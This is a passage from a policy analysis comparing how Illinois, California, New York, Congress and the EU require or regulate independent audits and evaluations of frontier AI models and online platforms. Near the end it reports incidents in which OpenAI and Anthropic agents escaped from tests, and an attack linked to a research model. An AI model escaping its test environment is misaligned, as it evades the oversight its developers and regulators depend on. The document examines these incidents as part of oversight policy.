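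### What earlier versions of SB 813 offered

The first version, from 2025, gave the outside organisations much more power. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, they would have certified that developers exercised heightened care and followed best practices for preventing injury and property damage. They could have decertified a model that didn't meet their requirements. The attorney general couldn't have modified the plans they worked from, and each applicant would have audited its own independence from industry, including its board and funding.

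LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary of that version, says a legal presumption might have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over certified models. Scholl objected to this bargain, which would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification.

By January 2026, SB 813 instead proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* lists Fathom, which has campaigned for liability protection, as the bill's source. A later draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would also have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" that could go beyond checking compliance with state law. The signed act contains neither the commission nor the advanced standard.

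The legislature thus removed most of the reward for verification without requiring it. That was probably better than giving companies legal protection in return for certificates of unknown quality. But it leaves developers with few reasons to take part, mainly that an audit might reassure customers and insurers or help in court.

### The register of auditors

AB 1405 covers anyone who sells a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public register. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering. Auditors will supply a list of the laws they audit against, their accreditations and their standard procedure, and will display their registration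 number in advertisements.

Registration doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. The agency must post a notice that registration is not a state endorsement, and the act doesn't require an examination. The act does require an auditor to assign a team with the necessary skills, but the agency would usually learn that a team lacked them only if somebody complained.

California's conflict rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor can't take an assignment if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable audit fee alone doesn't count. It also can't evaluate a system or control that it materially designed or operated for the client. The seller of monitoring software in the earlier example might be able to audit its customer in Illinois, but this rule would probably prevent that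 in California.

No one working on an audit may seek or negotiate for a job with the audited company. An auditor also can't assign anyone to the audit who, within the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The signed act has no such rule, so an auditor could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

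The same draft would have prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. That ban is gone too, so confidentiality now depends mostly on the contract between auditor and client. A good contract might let the auditor warn the state about a serious danger, but the client will usually have more power to set the terms.

California requires a more candid report than Illinois in one respect, because the auditor must describe anything within the scope that it didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require the client to publish it or send it to the state. Auditors must also keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. This could be awkward for an auditor doing a single audit to satisfy both states, because an Illinois developer may forbid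 it to take documents away. The auditor and developer could agree to keep the records in a sealed archive on the developer's premises.

Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct through the register's website. The agency may then investigate, and it can remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not punish employees for reporting violations. Licensed accountants can meet the conflict rules by following their profession's own standards, and if the agency finds that one has broken the act, the state's accountancy board investigates. This avoids duplicate rules, but the agency and the board will have to develop the same understanding of what a bad AI audit looks like.

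### One developer in two states

The table shows what changes under these laws for a hypothetical developer that offers its models in both states, has trained one with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and earns $600 million a year from 2026 onwards. It includes the earlier Californian dates in Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports them.

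| Date | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The developer needs a disclosure statement on file and must publish a report with each new model | SB 813 takes effect, with no new duty for the developer |
| 1 May 2027 | No change | The state is due to publish its criteria for verifiers |
| 1 December 2027 | No change | The state is due to complete key work on the register |
| 1 January 2028 | The developer must publish and follow a framework and hire an auditor every year | No new duty for the developer |
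| 1 January 2029 | The second year of audits begins | Only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law |

In 2028, the developer releases four models. It has promised in its framework to test each model for help with biological weapons before release, but it runs the fourth test a week late to meet a deadline. The Illinois auditor finds the delay in the test records. The auditor may decide that the developer has substantially complied overall, since it kept its promise three times out of four, and still report the late test as a material deviation. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The attorney general can then sue the developer for breaking its own framework and seek up to $1 million.

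In California, the same late test might never come to light. The developer has published a framework there too, but it doesn't have to let an outsider compare the framework with its records, and it faces no consequences if it chooses not to hire a designated verifier. If it does hire one, SB 813 directs the state to let it reuse work done for similar requirements where practicable, so the Illinois audit might cover much of the verification.

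Illinois requires the developer to publish the audit report on its website, where Californians can read it, so the law may inform the public in every state. But California can't make the auditor examine anything the Illinois law leaves out, and the reports would stop if the developer's revenue fell below the Illinois threshold.

Illinois specifies which companies must commission audits and relies on the market to supply competent auditors. California regulates auditors but does not require companies to hire them. If few companies commission audits in California before 2029, the state's register may list auditors with very little experience of auditing frontier developers, and the state will have few reports to judge them by.

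### California's recommendations of November

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on further measures. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one proposal under study would require frontier companies to embed a designated verifier in their laboratories for regular audits and evaluations. Another would require independent verification of the safety documents that companies already file.

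The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report with advice from four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verifiers would have sufficient access to the models and assess them on an ongoing basis. They would also give state regulators unredacted findings, so California would avoid the gap that the Illinois act leaves open.

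The list of recommendations in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* does not include a requirement that companies host verifiers on site. Ongoing assessment could mean verifiers working permanently inside the company, or regular tests over a secure connection, which would be cheaper and expose fewer secrets. If the legislature wants verifiers on site, it should write that into the law and specify whom they may talk to, because OpenAI's pilots show how much a company can narrow a promise of access when it writes the terms itself.

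The recommendations on money and selection are clearer. California would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so companies no longer hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. State assignment would relieve much of that pressure, provided companies couldn't refuse the auditors they were given.

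A less convincing idea is to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors. A 10 per cent surcharge, for example, would add $100,000 to a $1 million audit and $200,000 to a more thorough one that cost $2 million, giving companies another reason to prefer quick audits. A flat charge per developer wouldn't have this effect.

The report also proposes letting officials order the immediate shutdown of a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. A verifier's findings would then have far more practical effect than any audit in Illinois has, since a warning to the regulator could lead to a shutdown the same day. A false alarm would also do more harm, so verifiers would need a way to report uncertain evidence without overstating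 it.

None of this is binding. CalMatters reports that legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and that governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His statement, as quoted by CalMatters, doesn't mention compulsory verification. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, but its statement doesn't commit the company to anything.

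### Should a law require audits?

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that companies can too easily stage voluntary ones. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that a company may test its models to reassure the public without sincerely wanting to find problems, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. In Illinois, Pritzker told reporters that without legislation a few actors would escape accountability and ordinary people would bear the consequences, according to the Daily Herald. The Illinois bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

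Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT warns that a mandate can also produce poor audits. He told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. New York City's hiring law is a fairly good example of this problem. But a frontier developer that wants a thorough audit can still buy one under a mandate. A mandate would most change companies that would otherwise have no audit, and for them even a minimal check of test records against promises is an improvement.

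Another objection is that these laws address the wrong harms, or too few. California's November report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or children's mental health. The report argues that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to test for other harms later. That may be true of accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules, which apply to any subject, but it is less true of expertise, since someone who can test a model's knowledge of viruses may know nothing about how teenagers use chatbots.

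Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists thinks evaluators should share their work so that others can judge its quality. She also wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The Illinois act doesn't forbid developers to pool their money, so several of them could set up a common fund before 2028.

### New York and Congress

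New York's legislators dropped an audit clause from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the amended law contains no duty like the one in Illinois. New Yorkers will still benefit from the reports that Illinois requires large developers operating in both states to publish, but New York officials will have no audit requirement to enforce.

In Congress, the Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October 2026 that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called for a committee vote in September. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) also mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan put forward in June. Trahan has complained that no independent auditors verify developers' safety claims and that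 no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has just won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there. Gottheimer and Lawler's November bill would have the NSA conduct a review instead of a private auditor.

OpenAI wants a federal law that builds on the approaches of California, New York and Illinois. A single set of rules would save developers from preparing slightly different documents for each state, and a federal regulator could probably hire more experts than a state emergency agency. The administration is the obstacle, because President Trump favours faster development to compete with China and has dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". The White House Accord that he signed with six companies is voluntary.

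The Illinois act lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The federal audits must also cover the reporting of critical safety incidents, which the Illinois audit doesn't expressly include. A federal law that only required companies to test their own models wouldn't qualify, so the Illinois audit requirement would remain in force unless Congress expressly overrode it.

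## European law: audits of online platforms and outside evaluation of general-purpose AI

Illinois's first audits of AI developers won't begin until 2028, but the European Union already requires yearly audits of large online platforms. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Wikipedia. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence.

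### The rules for platform audits

The platform chooses and pays its auditor. The European Commission's detailed rules define an auditing organisation as one that the platform "has contracted" for the audit. Article 37 limits this relationship in three ways, as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* shows. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

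If an audit runs from January to June 2026, the ban on other services lasts from January 2025 to June 2027. Because the audits are yearly, a firm that keeps the client can never sell it such services. The Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021) had called for separating auditing from consulting because auditors might give good results to protect their consulting contracts. The final rule still allows a firm to sell the platform unrelated advice, or to give up the audit and return as a consultant a year later. The ten-year limit is also generous. Gujarat's limit was three years, and even that did little while factories could choose the next auditor.

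The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions, orally or in writing. It must not hamper the audit or try to influence it unduly. The Illinois act, by comparison, mentions materials but not interviews.

The audit report must give an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable, according to the text of the act in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then has a month to say in writing what it will do. It can reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any other step it has taken to fix the problem. For example, if an auditor recommended hiring Maltese-speaking moderators within six months, the platform could use translation software instead, but it would have to defend that choice in a document that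 the public and the Commission can read.

Platforms must publish the audit report and their response within three months of receiving the report. They may remove confidential information and details that would weaken security, but they must send the Commission and the national regulator the complete version, with reasons for each removal. Illinois law doesn't give the state's officials a right to the complete version.

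### What the published audits found

In the first round of reports, in 2024, every service except Wikipedia got a negative result (18 of 19), according to *From regulation to reality* in Compact, a magazine from KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the act. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* says the second round, in 2025, covered 23 services, but Temu and XNXX did not publish their reports with the others. Of the remaining 21, 19 got negative opinions, Snapchat got a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat, an adult webcam site, got a fully positive one.

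A single failed obligation is enough to make an auditor's overall opinion negative, so the large number of negative opinions does not disprove the worry that auditors flatter the companies that pay them. According to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, auditors in the first round found that companies complied with more than 85 per cent of the requirements on average. A platform that failed one duty out of 40 would get the same overall opinion as one that failed 20, so readers can learn very little from the opinion about how well a platform behaves.

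The 85 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. No second team systematically repeated the auditors' checks, so nobody can say how accurate they were. In Gujarat, repeat measurements revealed how far auditors of textile factories had overstated compliance, though audits of platforms may not have the same problem.

Most platforms hired one of a few accounting firms. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) covers the eight social media platforms in the first round of audits. EY audited five of them (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat), KPMG audited TikTok and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting instead.

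FTI's report on X was relatively critical. It gave negative opinions even on subjects that the Commission was already investigating, including X's management of systemic risks. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes this as a break with the norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through their industry coalition. X had a different auditor for the next round. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X may have switched for another reason, such as price, and one case can't show that platforms punish criticism. But the independence rules don't stop a platform from dropping an auditor it finds too strict, and other audit firms will have noticed that X replaced FTI.

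The depth of the audits is also in doubt. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined how the auditors of 19 services checked the data that platforms publish about their own conduct, which critics had long suspected of being unreliable or incomplete, and found significant challenges in how the auditors verified it. Audits also differ widely in method and technical depth when they cover AI systems, such as those that recommend posts. Tech Policy Press found that the platforms' own risk assessments added little to their published policies, which gives auditors a poor starting point. Auditors also need agreed methods for judging whether a recommendation system increases a risk, which more independence wouldn't provide.

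### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act doesn't require AI developers to undergo a yearly audit of this kind, but it does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, these risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

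A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with outside evaluators, and Meta hasn't signed the code.

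Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exemptions:

- The model is at least about as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that meets the code's conditions for comparison.
- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

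The developer makes the initial decision on whether an exemption applies and justifies it in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. The second exemption is understandable in a field that employs only a few hundred people. But a developer could cause its own shortage of evaluators by offering them three days of access and a contract that gives it broad redaction rights. Before accepting that no evaluator was available, the AI Office should ask what terms the developer offered.

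Signatories to the code commit to giving evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access can include the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues want for the first two assurance levels, but the meaning of "adequate" is open to dispute, and the developer again decides first. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access and may not retaliate against those who test responsibly and publish what they find. Signatories also choose these evaluators, using criteria they must publish.

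Developers who haven't signed may dispute that they need outside evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Lisbon in November that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts to test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 of the act requires developers to evaluate models and assess their risks, but it doesn't mention outside experts. Meta could therefore argue that thorough internal tests are enough, and the Commission would have to show they aren't.

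The AI Office is also working out who counts as independent. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should have subject expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A public score would make it harder for a developer to present a sympathetic consultant as independent. The office's October report on the proposal gives only its current views, so developers still have no settled list or pass mark.

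A second workshop, due in January 2027, will deal with embedded evaluators. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks what access evaluators should have to internal models and incident records, how to settle disputes over scope, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report. These questions cover much of what OpenAI's assessors have had to negotiate. The answers won't be binding by themselves, but they could give evaluators a standard to cite when a developer offers less.

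### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it. Unlike the institutes in Britain and the United States, it doesn't need the developer's agreement. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may check whether a developer is complying with the act if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

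Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops 95 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons, but sends the AI Office incomplete test records. After consulting the board, the Commission could appoint biosecurity experts and order the developer to give them the model with its filter off. The order would have to state the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for refusing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request broad access to a developer's model. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can include source code, model weights and the computers that run the model. It can also include every level of access that the developer's employees have, which Altman promised but OpenAI's assessors didn't get. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.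 This is useful because a developer that could see the evaluators' questions might prepare its answers or adjust a filter during the test.

The experts can come from an open call, a standing list, the scientific panel or a public tender. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider ties to the developer's competitors. Experts declare their interests and must stay independent throughout their appointment.

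These ties don't automatically disqualify anyone. An expert who worked for OpenAI ten months ago could still evaluate an Anthropic model, or perhaps even an OpenAI one, if the Commission were satisfied that the expert was independent. A strict ban might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work, since METR, Apollo and Transluce have all worked with developers. The Commission could make its judgement easier to trust by publishing each expert's declaration and explaining why it was accepted. The developer may object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

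In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the European market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the act and a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the act covers. An evaluator's findings could provide that evidence.

### Notified bodies

Under the AI Act, companies can't lawfully sell some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in some medical devices, without a certificate from a notified body. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess these systems.

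The company usually chooses and pays the notified body, which must be independent of the company, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body can't have helped to design or market high-risk AI systems, and it can't offer consulting that might compromise its judgement. Most other high-risk systems, including hiring software, need only the company's own assessment, so New York City's requirements for hiring software are stricter than the EU's in this respect.

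The Brussels Times reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until the rules apply, there will be little evidence of whether the notified bodies are strict.

### How the arrangements compare

The AI Act has two columns in the table because the checks developers arrange under the code differ so much from the Commission's own.

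| | DSA audit | Outside evaluation under the code | Commission evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The platform chooses | The developer chooses | The Commission chooses |
| Payment | The platform pays | The developer pays, or the evaluator uses other funds | The Commission pays |
| Timing | Every year | As part of assessing a model's risks, unless an exemption applies | When the Commission has grounds to act |
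| Access | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | Adequate for the evaluation | Whatever the Commission's order specifies, within the purpose of the evaluation |
| Publication | The platform publishes a version with any redactions, and regulators get the full report | Available reports go to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality | Article 92 contains no duty to publish |
| Maximum fine for breaking the act | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same, including for refusing access |

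The DSA figure comes from Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, a page advertising the firm's help with these audits. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the figures for the AI Act. The maximum AI Act fine for a developer with €600 million in turnover would be €18 million, far more than the $1 million that Illinois can seek for a first violation. Under both laws, a bad audit or evaluation doesn't automatically lead to a fine, because the Commission must establish that the company broke the law. Under the AI Act, it must also give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

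In the Commission's evaluations, the developer neither selects nor pays the evaluator, which removes the two causes of trouble in Gujarat. But a developer might go years without an evaluation, whereas a platform is audited every year. The Commission could combine the strengths of both systems by repeating a sample of the tests that developers commission under the code, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. Article 92 may not allow purely random checks of compliance, because the Commission must first find that the information it has is insufficient. Its power to investigate systemic risks is less restricted.

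The DSA is clearly ahead on publication. Its reports are uneven, but researchers can compare them and point out their faults. If the Commission evaluated a model and published only that it had closed the case, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model was safe or the tests were weak.

### The first months of enforcement

By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not evaluated any model under Article 92, and it had not announced the appointment of any experts to do so. It has many candidates on its scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the panel has 60 members, who serve two-year terms. They advise the AI Office, but would need a separate appointment to evaluate a particular model.

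So far the Commission has asked developers for information, sending its first formal requests in the last week of August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that these covered independent external evaluations, among other subjects. On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. This gives the Commission a good argument that its information is insufficient, which is the first ground for an evaluation.

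The scientific panel helped write the November questions. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still discussing what its first work on evaluations should cover, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The incidents also raise a legal dispute that could limit the new power. Some lawyers say the AI Act applies only to models on the market, not to those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but that the act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Even if courts accept this, the Commission could examine an unreleased model only after it had caused trouble outside the company. It might have been unable to examine the research model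 behind most of the Hugging Face attack until the attack began.

Staffing is another limit. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough evaluation took six people four months, the unit could complete about 18 a year with all its staff doing nothing else. Outside experts would help, but the unit would still have to define their task and check their work.

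The Commission doesn't sell AI models or depend on developers' fees, but it faces political pressure. Soares reports that after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Most of the leading developers are American, so an evaluation that kept one of their models off the market could start a trade dispute. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably influence how they are used for years.

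Three nonprofits, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, have since urged EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports their complaint that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results. The Commission could start by choosing one developer's account of its outside evaluations from the replies to its August questions and asking the evaluators whether it is accurate.
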